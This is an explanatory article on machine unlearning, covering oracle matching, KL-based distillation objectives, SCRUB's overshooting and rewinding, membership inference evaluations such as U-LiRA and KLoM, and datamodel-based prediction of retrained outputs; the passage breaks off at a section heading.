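# Matching an unlearned model's outputs to a reference model that never saw the forget data

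## What does it mean to match a model that never saw the data?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a machine-learning model that has already learned from them. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Interest grew with privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Erasing a record's effect on a model is harder than erasing the record from a database, because training has spread that effect over the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data. Researchers have trained thousands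 of models on that collection. Developers also use unlearning for copyrighted, toxic, outdated or deliberately corrupted training data.

The forget set is the training examples, or the body of knowledge, whose influence unlearning is meant to remove. The retain set is the training examples whose influence the model may keep. The original model learned from both. A retrained model, which many papers call the "oracle", is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so it never saw the forget data. One family of unlearning methods adjusts the original model until its answers on the forget set resemble those of a model that never saw that data. The reference is whatever supplies the answers to imitate.

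Retraining without the forget data would produce a model that never saw it, but this is too expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated that about $500 million of OpenAI's computing expenditure in 2024 went to the final training runs behind its released models. Each new deletion request would require another run. A cheaper method is to split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their predictions, so that a deletion requires retraining only the model whose part held the example. But each part must be large enough to train an accurate model, as Hayes and colleagues point out, and if the forget set is scattered over most of the parts, this method costs roughly as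 much as full retraining.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly between training runs, so retraining twice gives two different models. Strictly speaking, "the retrained model" is therefore a distribution over models, and the formal definitions of unlearning compare distributions.

A training algorithm A produces the original model A(D) from the full training data D, and the retrained model A(D∖S) from the data without the forget set S. An unlearning algorithm U is exact, in the sense that Ginart and colleagues introduced for single data points, when U(A(D), S, D) has the same distribution as A(D∖S). This means unlearning is as likely as retraining to produce any given model.

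That is a severe demand for a large neural network, and most work uses a looser one. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, worked with (ε, δ)-unlearning, a notion borrowed from differential privacy, the mathematical theory of limiting what a published result reveals about one person. In the form that Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, give it, two inequalities must hold for every set R of possible models:

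Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

R can be any property of a model that someone might check, such as "gives this patient's diagnosis a probability above 90%". The number ε limits how many times likelier that property can be after unlearning than after retraining, or the reverse. The limit is a factor of about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 at ε = 1. A small extra allowance, δ, covers rare outcomes that exceed this limit. When both ε and δ are zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning.

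The same condition can be read as a guessing game in which an observer receives one model and must say whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues use a known result that the observer's two error rates cannot both be small when ε and δ are small. If δ is zero and the two error rates are equal, each is at least 1/(1 + e^ε). This minimum is 50% at ε = 0, which is pure guessing, 27% at ε = 1, and less than 1% at ε = 5.

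Most proofs that an algorithm meets such a bound require a convex loss, roughly one whose surface has a single valley. The losses of deep neural networks are not convex, and only a handful of recent methods have guarantees for such networks. Methods that match a network's outputs to a reference generally have no proven ε, so the evidence for them comes from measurement.

### Outputs instead of weights

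Although the definitions are about whole models, the distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained ones is of little use for judging whether the models match. Swapping two internal units of a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not its outputs, so two models can be far apart and compute the same function. Two models retrained without the forget data can also end up far apart by chance alone. Hayes and colleagues observe that nobody knows how small the distance would have to be.

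Closeness to the reference model does not prove that a model has unlearned the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that two datasets that share no examples can produce almost identical weights. Each training step depends only on an average over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can yield nearly the same average. A developer could therefore leave a model unchanged and still construct a plausible training history without the deleted data. The researchers conclude that unlearning can be established only by inspecting the procedure. Their argument concerns comparisons of weights, but it also applies to outputs, since models with identical weights give identical answers.

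Outputs are easier to compare than distributions over millions of weights. Triantafillou and colleagues feed one forget example to many unlearned models and many retrained models. From each model they record a single number, a rescaled version of the probability it assigns to the correct label. They can then check whether the two sets of numbers are similarly distributed.

Matching outputs is a weaker condition than matching weights. Models with the same weights must give the same answers, but models with different weights can also do so, and agreement on the tested prompts need not extend to others. In earlier theoretical work, Neel and colleagues distinguished algorithms whose entire saved state must be indistinguishable from the result of retraining from those that need only publish an indistinguishable model and may keep a private working copy that fails the test. The second kind can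 be more efficient, but people have to trust whoever holds the copy.

### The objective

For an image classifier, the output is a probability for each class. For a language model it is a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the comparison repeats at every position in the answer. The usual measure of the gap between two such distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

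KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens t of P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t))

KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The sum is weighted by P, so swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

Training one model to reproduce another's output distribution is called distillation. The model being imitated is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. Here the student starts as a copy of the original model, the reference stays fixed, and training minimises a sum of two terms:

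L(θ) = λ · [average over forget prompts x of KL(p_ref(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))] + (1 − λ) · [average over retain examples (x, y) of −ln p_θ(y | x)]

Here θ denotes the student's weights, p_ref the reference's probabilities and p_θ the student's. The KL term pulls the student's answers on forget prompts towards the reference's. The other term is the ordinary training loss on retained data, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. *Lightweight machine unlearning in neural network* (Chen, Wang and Huang, 2021) used essentially this loss, with a reference trained on a random subset of the retain set, and reported unlearning 15 times faster than retraining. Some methods instead preserve retained behaviour by keeping the student's outputs on retain prompts close to the original model's.

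Without a loss term for the retain set, unlearning can also harm performance on the retained data, because the same weights produce all of the model's outputs. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) pushed a student's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set alone, and accuracy on the retain set fell as well.

A reference model shows how a model would answer without having seen the forget data, which is different from answering badly. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) makes this distinction its main criticism of methods that just raise the loss on forget examples or train on random labels. An image classifier retrained without certain photographs of dogs will still recognise many of them, because it has learned from plenty of others. The right amount of forgetting may therefore be almost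 none for those photographs but a lot for an unusual one. Without the retrained model's answers, nobody knows where to stop on each example, which *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) calls the "missing targets" problem.

### A three-token example

Suppose a prompt asks where a certain person was born, and only three answers are possible. The answer in the forget set is Leeds. A model that was never trained on text about this person would put most of its probability on London and some on Leeds. The third model in the table has overshot, because it does worse on the forget example than a model that never saw it. The numbers in the table are invented.

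| Model | Leeds | London | York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Overshooting | 0.0001 | 0.6666 | 0.3333 |

The divergence from the reference to the original model is

0.10 · ln(0.10/0.90) + 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.08) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.02) ≈ −0.22 + 1.21 + 0.81 = 1.80 nats.

Most of this divergence comes from London and York, to which the original model assigns far too little probability. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, reduces the divergence by changing each token's score in proportion to the difference between the student's probability and the reference's. At the start, Leeds is 0.80 too high, London 0.52 too low and York 0.28 too low. These differences shrink to zero as the student approaches the reference, so the updates stop there. A method that only lowers the probability of Leeds doesn't stop at the reference and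 can continue until it reaches the result in the last row of the table.

How bad is that last row? With the reference first, which is the forward direction, the divergence is

0.10 · ln(0.10/0.0001) + 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.6666) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.3333) ≈ 0.69 − 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.60 nats.

In the reverse divergence, which puts the student first, the Leeds term almost disappears because it is weighted by the student's probability of 0.0001. The London and York terms are about 0.07 and 0.04, and the total is about 0.10 nats. If the student's probability for Leeds falls by another factor of a thousand, the forward divergence roughly doubles, to 1.29 nats, while the reverse divergence barely changes.

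So forward KL penalizes a student for ruling out an answer that is plausible under the reference, while reverse KL penalizes it for favouring one that is nearly impossible under the reference. Swapping the last two rows gives an example of the second case, where the reference gives Leeds 0.0001 and the student still gives it 0.10. The forward divergence is now only 0.10 nats, while the reverse is 0.60. Forward KL is therefore a good guard against overshooting, but it can put only a small penalty on a leftover memory when the reference gives the answer almost no probability. Chen and colleagues and Mirlach and colleagues both use the forward direction.

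A test that checks only whether "Leeds" is no longer the top answer would miss this problem, because both the reference and the overshooting model would pass. If the test instead treats a lower probability for "Leeds" as better, the overshooting model scores better than the reference.

### Membership inference

Overshooting matters for privacy because of membership inference, the practice of guessing from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in its training data. Attackers can do this because models tend to do better on examples they trained on. Hayes and colleagues describe the attack as a game in which a challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training example or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker has to say which it is. In the unlearning version, the model has been unlearned and the training example comes from the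 forget set. If unlearned and retrained models had the same distribution, no attacker could beat chance at telling a forgotten example from an unseen one.

An attacker can look for models that predict the true answer too badly as well as too well. In the Leeds example, the loss on the true answer (the negative logarithm of its probability) is 0.11 for the original model, 2.30 for the reference and 9.21 for the overshooting model. An attacker who knows that unseen facts of this sort usually give losses near 2.3 will find 9.21 at least as suspicious as 0.11. Triantafillou and colleagues found that a single cut-off was sometimes not enough to separate unlearned from retrained models, and added attacks with two cut-offs, which can pick out values in a band.

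For Kurmanji and colleagues, the right amount of error depends on the purpose. A developer removing a harmful bias may want as many errors on the forget set as possible. To protect a user's privacy, the error should be only as high as a retrained model's, since conspicuous failure on an example can reveal that someone had it deleted. A language model can reveal a deletion without giving a wrong answer. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) score several ways in which an unlearned model's response can look abnormal beside ordinary output. They explain that an attacker gains evidence that the data was once in the training set and that its owner asked for its removal.

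Averages can hide differences between individual examples. A loss of 2.3 may be normal for an obscure birthplace and very odd for the capital of France. Hayes and colleagues found, on both small image classifiers and the language model PaLM 2, that attacks that fit a separate rule to each example are much stronger than attacks that use one rule for all of them. They also found that earlier papers, which commonly used the weaker attacks, had overstated the privacy that unlearning provides. An attacker who can compare the model before and after the deletion has a further advantage. Neel and colleagues note that the usual definitions of unlearning don't protect against this comparison, because they cover only the unlearned model.

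The attack can also be used to test claims about ε. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly trained and unlearned models with random selections of data, then guessed from each finished model which batches it had unlearned and which it had never seen. They converted the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε. The bounds were very small for algorithms with a mathematical guarantee, which is consistent with the guarantees but does not prove them. For algorithms without one, the bound often exceeded 50 to 60, where e^ε is above 10^21 and the definition no longer protects anyone in practice. The tests used a standard image dataset and text by Shakespeare, and the auditor knew the initial weights and the order of the training data, which an outsider normally would not.

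### Kinds of reference

The retrained model is the natural reference and the one that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. *Position* (2026), a paper objecting to loose use of the term "machine unlearning" for language models, keeps retraining without the forget set as the only baseline, whereas Georgiev and colleagues would accept any distribution of useful models that does not depend on the forget set. SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, does without a clean reference and moves the student away from the original model on forget examples. The references in use are:

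- **The retrained model:** researchers train it for small experiments, either to score other methods or to imitate directly, as in oracle matching.
- **Predicted outputs:** a statistical estimate of what the retrained model would answer, without training it.
- **A model trained on part of the retain set:** cheaper than full retraining and equally free of the forget data.
- **Answers on held-out examples:** the original model's average output on examples of the same classes that it never trained on.
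- **An artificial target:** equal probability for every class, or the outputs of a deliberately incompetent teacher.
- **A smaller model or one from another family:** a separate model that has not learned the forget data.
- **An altered copy of the original model:** the model's own output distribution, reshaped to lower the forgotten answer.

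## How does SCRUB unlearn without a clean reference, and where does it overshoot?

SCRUB, introduced by Kurmanji and colleagues in 2023, does not require a model trained without the forget data. It became a standard baseline for unlearning in image classifiers, and Georgiev and colleagues chose it as their main baseline because it had done best on demanding tests. SCRUB trains a student model using the original model, which learned from the forget set, as the teacher. Training pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's on retain examples and pushes them away on forget examples. SCRUB does not specify what the student should output on forget examples instead, whereas methods with an incompetent teacher supply a second set of outputs to copy on those examples.

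### The objective and the training schedule

The student starts as an exact copy of the original model, whose weights stay fixed. For an example x, let d(x; θ) be the divergence between the two models' outputs:

d(x; θ) = KL(p_orig(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))

SCRUB minimises a sum of three terms:

L(θ) = α · [average over retain examples x of d(x; θ)] + γ · [average over retain examples (x, y) of −ln p_θ(y | x)] − [average over forget examples x of d(x; θ)]

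The first term keeps the student close to the original model on retained data. The second is the ordinary training loss on the same data, which Kurmanji and colleagues found gives a small but consistent extra protection for accuracy. The weights α and γ balance these two terms against the third, which rewards distance from the original model on the forget set. Results changed little when they varied both weights between 0.1 and 3.

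The minus sign in front of the third term makes overshooting possible. In the earlier birthplace example, where the original model gives Leeds a probability of 0.90, d is 1.76 nats for the reference and 7.97 nats for the overshooting model, so SCRUB's forget term gives the overshooting model a much lower loss. Dividing the probability of Leeds by another thousand would add 6.2 nats to d, which has no upper limit.

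SCRUB's forget updates also keep growing as the student passes the reference, whereas updates that train a student to match a reference shrink as it gets close. A gradient step on the forget term lowers the student's score for Leeds in proportion to the gap between the original model's probability for Leeds and the student's. That gap is 0.80 when the student reaches the reference and 0.90 when it has overshot. Only the retain terms and the decision to stop limit how far the student moves.

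Minimising all three terms together made the loss oscillate, because the same weights had to stay close to the teacher on some images and move away from it on others. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore alternate between max-steps, each a pass through the forget set that increases d there, and min-steps, each a pass through the retain set that lowers the two retain terms. The schedule can end with extra min-steps to repair any damage to performance on the retain set. To remove a whole class from a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used two max-steps and three min-steps. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB ran five to eight times faster than retraining.

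In experiments on a five-class subset of CIFAR-10, the forget error (the share of forget examples that the model misclassifies) rose and then fell when training used too few max-steps. Without the closing min-steps, training never achieved a high forget error and low errors elsewhere at the same time.

A very high forget error is sometimes correct. In one test, Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 50 images from each of two classes, trained a model on the result, and put the 100 mislabelled images in the forget set. On test images, the original model confused the two classes 92 times on average, the retrained model 18.3 times and SCRUB 19.7 times. The retrained model predicted something other than the false label for about 90% of the forget set, so a method that pushes predictions hard away from those labels ends up with a similar forget error.

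### Rewinding to a single number

For correctly labelled photographs of which the retain set holds many similar examples, a retrained model makes far fewer errors, and SCRUB can go well past it. Kurmanji and colleagues added a procedure called SCRUB+R, for "rewind", to deal with this:

1. Set aside validation images with the same distribution as the forget set. If the forget set contains only dogs, the validation images are also all dogs.
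2. Run SCRUB as usual and save a copy of the model, a checkpoint, after every epoch.
3. Measure the final model's error on the validation images.
4. Go back to the checkpoint whose forget error is closest to that number.

The model never trained on the validation images, so it can classify them correctly only by generalising from other images. By the end of the run, the reasoning goes, SCRUB has removed as much as it can of what the model learned from the forget set, and the remaining ability comes from the retain set. The final validation error should then be about the same as a retrained model's error on the forget set, so this one number stands in for the reference model. If the validation error is 30%, SCRUB+R looks for a checkpoint that misclassifies 30 out of 100 forget images, regardless of which 30 they are.

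The third step is weak because it takes its measurement from the most heavily altered model in the run. If making the model forget some dogs has also damaged its recognition of other dogs, the validation error will be too high and the chosen checkpoint will still overshoot.

Kurmanji and colleagues tested rewinding by deleting 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from two kinds of network. For All-CNN, a small convolutional network, the forget error was 26.7% after retraining, 33.0% after SCRUB and 26.3% after rewinding, which is very close to retraining. For the ResNet, it was 29.3% after retraining, 71.7% after SCRUB and 19.3% after rewinding, so rewinding went back too far on average. The rewound ResNet's error also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points over three runs.

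Small forget sets are even harder. When the researchers made a larger network unlearn ten images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the forget error was 19% after retraining, 45% after SCRUB and 40% after rewinding. With only ten images, misclassifying one more raises the forget error by ten percentage points, so it is a coarse guide to the right checkpoint. With twenty images, rewinding came closer to retraining, with a forget error of 23% against 19.5%.

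The validation images also have to resemble the forget set in more than their class label. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2024) considers a classifier trained on broad categories such as "people" that then has to forget only the boys and girls. In its experiments, a retrained model was far from equally accurate on the forgotten images and the rest of the category. Validation images drawn from all "people" would include many men and women, whom the retrained model still recognises, and would set the target error too low.

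Rewinding also cannot help when SCRUB has forgotten too little, because no saved checkpoint has a high enough forget error. Kurmanji and colleagues tuned SCRUB to protect accuracy on retained and validation data, and they acknowledge that this can stop a run too early.

### Membership inference with and without rewinding

To test privacy, the researchers trained a simple classifier to attack the unlearned model. The classifier used only the model's loss on an image to predict whether the image came from the forget set or from unseen test images of the same class. They fitted the classifier on some of the losses and scored it on others, so chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives the averages over three runs for the ResNet and the 100 deleted CIFAR-10 images.

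| Model | Forget error (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Retrained | 29.3 | 54.0 |
| SCRUB | 71.7 | 78.0 |
| SCRUB+R | 19.3 | 58.7 |

SCRUB without rewinding made the deleted images easier to identify than they had been before unlearning. Rewinding removed most of the added risk, although the attack still did somewhat better than against the retrained model. Rewinding did not help with the ten CIFAR-100 images. The attack was right 56% of the time against SCRUB and 61% against SCRUB with rewinding (SCRUB+R), but results varied between runs by much more than that difference.

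SCRUB did not need rewinding to delete a whole class. A model that has never seen a class cannot predict its label, so the retrained ResNet got every forget image wrong. SCRUB did too, and the attack was close to chance against both. Overshooting is mainly a risk when the forget set is a small part of a class, because a model trained on the rest of the class still recognises most of the deleted images.

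Kurmanji and colleagues also adapted LiRA, a much stronger attack that judges each image separately. Their attacker trained 256 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran the unlearning algorithm on 10,000 different forget sets for each model. For every image, the attacker could then compare how confident models are after unlearning it with how confident they are if they never saw it. SCRUB+R resisted this attack better than the other unlearning methods did, especially when the attacker was allowed few false alarms.

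But the researchers did not rewind in this experiment, because of its scale. Instead, they discarded SCRUB runs whose forget and validation errors differed by more than 0.1. The result is good evidence that runs with roughly the right forget error are harder to attack, but weaker evidence that rewinding can turn a bad run into a good one.

Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for a deletion. Hayes and colleagues found that SCRUB was one of two leading algorithms that increased privacy leakage for more than half of the training examples outside the forget set. SCRUB+R checks only the forget error, so it would not detect this.

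### The missing targets

Even a perfect estimate of the retrained model's average error would not determine how far to push each image. Georgiev and colleagues point out that this missing targets problem affects retained examples too. Retraining may raise the loss on a retained example if the forget set contained images that had helped the model recognise it, whereas SCRUB is designed to keep that loss low.

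Suppose two photographs both start with a loss of 0.05. A retrained model would have a loss of 0.1 on the first, an ordinary dog, and 2.3 on the second, a very unusual one. If each epoch of unlearning adds 0.5 to both losses, the first photograph passes its target during the first epoch, while the second takes four and a half epochs to reach its own. After two epochs both losses are 1.05, which is far too high for the ordinary dog and far too low for the unusual one. The average is still close to the correct average of 1.2, so someone checking only averages would think this was a good time to stop.

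Real examples also change at different speeds, which Hayes and colleagues give as a basic reason why existing methods cannot protect all examples equally. They found that a simple way of choosing a separate stopping point for each example did not improve privacy. Even the order of the examples during training had a large effect on which ones were vulnerable afterwards.

Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual CIFAR-10 images during SCRUB unlearning. They first trained a set of models without the forget set and fitted a bell curve to those models' outputs on each image. As SCRUB ran, they calculated the likelihood of the unlearned models' average output under that curve. The likelihood rises as an image approaches its target and falls if SCRUB pushes it past. Images reached their highest likelihood at different times, and for many forget images it then fell as training continued. The researchers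 counted an image as overshot if its final likelihood was more than 10% below its highest. This happened often with SCRUB but rarely with oracle matching, which trains the student on a retrained model's outputs and so gives it the targets that SCRUB lacks.

The same overshoot can happen in a much simpler model, ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression has exactly one correct unlearned model, so the distance to it is easy to measure. Georgiev and colleagues fitted a model to 100 points and then removed five with a simpler relative of SCRUB, using gradient descent on the retained points and gradient ascent on the removed ones. The model first moved quickly towards the correct solution, because raising the loss on the removed points initially helped, and then diverged. In this setting, the size of the gradient on the retained data gives some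 indication of when to stop, but the researchers saw no obvious way to use that signal in neural networks.

### Tuning and later comparisons

Without target outputs to match, SCRUB depends heavily on its settings. Georgiev and colleagues tuned it separately for each of nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, choosing from 48 combinations of learning rate, batch size and epoch count. They compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained models, image by image. Oracle matching came much closer to the retrained models than SCRUB did, and the earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. On the forget set they examined most closely, SCRUB worked tolerably only within a less than tenfold range of learning rates.

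SCRUB reduced accuracy most when the images in the forget set were similar to each other. The model's accuracy was 88.4% after SCRUB removed 100 random images and 82.0% after it removed 100 closely related ones, compared with 88.5% for the retrained model in both cases. These figures come from settings chosen only for the best match on the forget set, so more cautious settings might have preserved more accuracy but given a worse match.

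Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, compared SCRUB with four other methods on image classifiers of many widths, retuning every method at each width. For privacy, they looked for settings that made the average loss on the forget set equal to the average loss on unseen images of the same classes, with a penalty for lost accuracy. This criterion, which matches only averages, is close to the idea behind SCRUB+R. But it takes both losses from the same model, while SCRUB+R sets a target with one checkpoint and applies it to another.

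On the ResNets, Alon and Dar tried 100 combinations of settings for SCRUB and between 5 and 25 for each other method, and SCRUB accounted for about two thirds of their 64,656 unlearning runs. The methods usually worked best on networks wide enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, where they improved privacy considerably with a reasonable loss of accuracy. Narrow networks left less room for improvement, in some cases because the original model already leaked little.

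Removing bias from wide networks required a method that uses the forget set, as SCRUB does. A method that trained only on the retain set left too much of the unwanted behaviour. The case for SCRUB is stronger for removing bias than for privacy, because Alon and Dar measured privacy with a basic attack on the loss rather than a stronger attack tailored to each example.

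## What happens when the clean model's outputs are available or can be predicted?

SCRUB overshoots because it has no target output for each example. Georgiev and colleagues, in a paper also titled *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*, asked what would change if a developer had the retrained model's outputs but not its weights. Anyone who had those outputs would already have retrained the model, so this began as a thought experiment. They found that briefly fine-tuning an image classifier on these outputs made it behave much like a retrained one. They then made the method usable by replacing the real outputs with statistical predictions.

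### Oracle matching

Oracle matching compares logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. Let f_x(θ) be the logits that a model with weights θ produces for image x, and let θ_ret be the retrained model's weights. Starting from the original model, training minimises

L(θ) = average over fine-tuning images x of ‖f_x(θ) − f_x(θ_ret)‖²

The expression inside the average sums the squared differences over all classes. The fine-tuning images are the whole forget set plus a random sample of the retain set.

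Oracle matching also takes its targets for retained images from the retrained model. If retraining lowers the model's confidence on one of these images, matching lowers the student's score for it too.

The updates shrink as the student approaches its target, as in KL matching. Unlike KL divergence, squared error penalises a logit that is one point too high as much as one that is one point too low, and it gives errors on very unlikely classes the same weight as errors on likely ones.

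The fine-tuned model might have matched the retrained model only on the sampled images, so the test had to cover images outside the sample.

### Two ways to score the match

The strictest existing test was U-LiRA, the attack that Hayes and colleagues built to judge each example separately. For an example x, it works as follows:

1. Train many models on random selections of the data and run the unlearning algorithm on them.
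2. Record ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class for x, from models that unlearned x and from models that never trained on it.
3. Fit a bell curve to each of the two groups of numbers.
4. Compute the same number for the model under attack, and guess "unlearned" if the first curve is higher at that point.

Suppose the curve for models that unlearned x is centred at −1, the curve for models that never trained on x is centred at 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The attacker faces equal numbers of forgotten and unseen examples. If the model under attack gives −0.5, the first curve is e ≈ 2.7 times as high as the second there, so the attacker puts the probability that x was in the training data at 73%. If unlearning were perfect, the attacker's accuracy would be 50%.

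Hayes and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 10,240 unlearned models, made by unlearning 40 forget sets from each of 256 original models. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and a basic attack on the model's outputs were right more than 78% of the time. The basic attack's accuracy fell below 55% against SCRUB, which made SCRUB look safer than it did under U-LiRA.

However, U-LiRA can also give a perfect score to a ruined model. Suppose an unlearning algorithm makes every model give the same output for all images. The attacker then can't tell forgotten images from unseen ones and has to give the same answer for all of them, which is correct half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, just as after perfect unlearning. A classifier that guesses at random passes for the same reason. Georgiev and colleagues produced this failure with a real algorithm, gradient ascent, by setting the learning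 rate too high. U-LiRA's accuracy came close to 50% while the model's accuracy on validation images dropped by 20%.

They therefore proposed a more direct measure, the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. A margin measures how strongly a model favours the correct class over the others. For each image x,

KLoM(x) = KL(margins of retrained models on x ‖ margins of unlearned models on x)

The researchers collect margins from 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models, sort them into 20 bins and compare the two histograms. A score of zero means the histograms are identical. To avoid dividing by zero, they give empty bins a probability of 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12.

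For example, suppose half of the retrained models fall into one bin and half into the next. If the unlearned models split 90 to 10 over the same bins, the score is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. If they all fall into the first bin, the score is about 5.1. In one test of learning rates, the researchers chose 6 as the highest score that was close to reasonable unlearning. That threshold is lenient, since even the unlearned models that all fall into one bin in this example would meet it.

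A random classifier fails KLoM because its margins are nothing like those of the retrained models. KLoM also needs only about 100 unlearning runs, compared with about 2,000 for U-LiRA, and it works for forget sets of closely related images. But KLoM compares collections of models, so it measures how well an algorithm works and cannot certify the one model a developer releases. U-LiRA attacks individual models and needs no bins, although it depends on the bell curves fitting well.

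### Results with real outputs

Georgiev and colleagues tested oracle matching on two image classifiers: ResNet-9, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18, trained on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet with 17 broad classes. Some forget sets were random, and others were groups of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. These groups are harder to unlearn than a whole class, and the researchers considered them closer to practical use. They scored forget, retain and validation images separately and reported the 95th percentile score for each, so a good average could not make up for a poor match on a minority of images.

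Oracle matching came close to the retrained models on all three groups with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, not counting the computation used to train the retrained model that supplied the targets. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set took more than 60% of a full retraining run to do as well on the forget set.

Fine-tuning on 2,000 retained CIFAR-10 images, about 4% of the full dataset, was enough for the student to match the retrained model on most of the other retained images, as long as the forget set made up a large enough share of the mix. This result suggests that the original model's weights are not far from weights that behave like a retrained model, and that a few thousand target outputs are enough to find them.

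Because overshooting was rare, a developer can train long enough to finish unlearning the slowest images without making the results worse for the others. Oracle matching also worked across a much wider range of learning rates than SCRUB did.

The comparison favoured the older methods, though they still did worse than oracle matching. The researchers tuned the older methods separately for every forget set and picked the best results, but they kept most of oracle matching's settings fixed after an initial search. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), which uses KLoM to test gradient ascent on image classifiers, argues that choosing the best run after seeing its score gives a biased picture of what a method can do.

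### Predicting the outputs with datamodels

Georgiev and colleagues used data attribution, the study of how individual training examples affect a model's outputs, to do without the retrained model. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) had shown that a simple linear formula can often predict a network's output on an image from a list of its training examples. Each training example i has a coefficient β_i(x), its estimated influence on the output for image x. The prediction for a training set S′ is a constant β_0 plus the coefficients of all the examples in S′.

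To estimate the coefficients, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output on x. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. If models trained on a certain photograph tend to score x higher for "dog", that photograph gets a positive coefficient for the dog logit.

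Removing the forget set takes its coefficients out of the sum. The rest of the sum is the predicted output of a model trained on everything, and the original model already supplies that output. Georgiev and colleagues therefore start from the original model's real logits and subtract:

h(x) = f_x(θ_orig) − [sum over forget examples i of β_i(x)]

In an invented example with three classes, the forget set holds a photograph of a dog, a near-duplicate of that photograph and a picture of a truck. The table shows how each image influences the logits for the original dog photograph.

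| Class | Original logit | Influence of the photograph itself | Influence of the near-duplicate | Influence of the truck | Predicted logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Cat | 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Horse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The original model gives "dog" a probability of 95%. The predicted logits give "dog" 44%, "cat" 53% and "horse" 3%, so a retrained model is predicted to narrowly mistake this dog for a cat. At the start of fine-tuning, the squared error on the photograph is 2.4² + 0.8² = 6.4. The error falls to zero when the student gives "dog" 44%, and pushing that probability lower would raise the error again.

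The formula on its own, called DM-Direct, can serve as an unlearning method. It needs no fine-tuning because it corrects the original model's outputs each time someone runs the model. On CIFAR-10, its outputs were close to the retrained models' for almost all images. But the original model has to stay in use, which may defeat the purpose if privacy requires deleting it. Each new image also needs its own coefficients, and the corrected model can't be shared as a set of weights.

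Datamodel matching (DMM) removes these drawbacks. It computes predictions h(x) for the forget set and a sample of the retain set, then runs oracle matching with them as the targets. On both datasets, it did nearly as well as oracle matching with real outputs and better than all the earlier methods. Over the nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, the resulting models averaged 89.7% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for the retrained models. Unlearning had therefore not damaged the models, but their higher accuracy shows that they did not match the retrained models perfectly.

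### Influences between examples

The largest coefficient for a training image is usually its own, since leaving an image out of training hurts the model's prediction on that image most. A method that needs less computation might use only these self-influences, which other researchers call memorisation scores. In the invented example, subtracting only the photograph's own influence gives logits of 3.4, 2.5 and 0.0, and a 69% probability for the dog. That probability is too high because retraining would also leave out the near-duplicate.

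Georgiev and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. For random forget sets, self-influences alone did as well as the full set of coefficients, because two random images are rarely closely related. When the forget set contained similar images, self-influences alone did worse, particularly on the worst-predicted images, and multiplying them all by a constant could not correct this. Real deletion requests often cover related material, such as one person's photographs or one author's books, so tests on random forget sets can make a method look better than it would be in use.

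Multiplying the full coefficients by about 0.9 improved the match slightly. The same factor worked for different types of forget set, so a developer could choose it in advance.

### What the predictions cost

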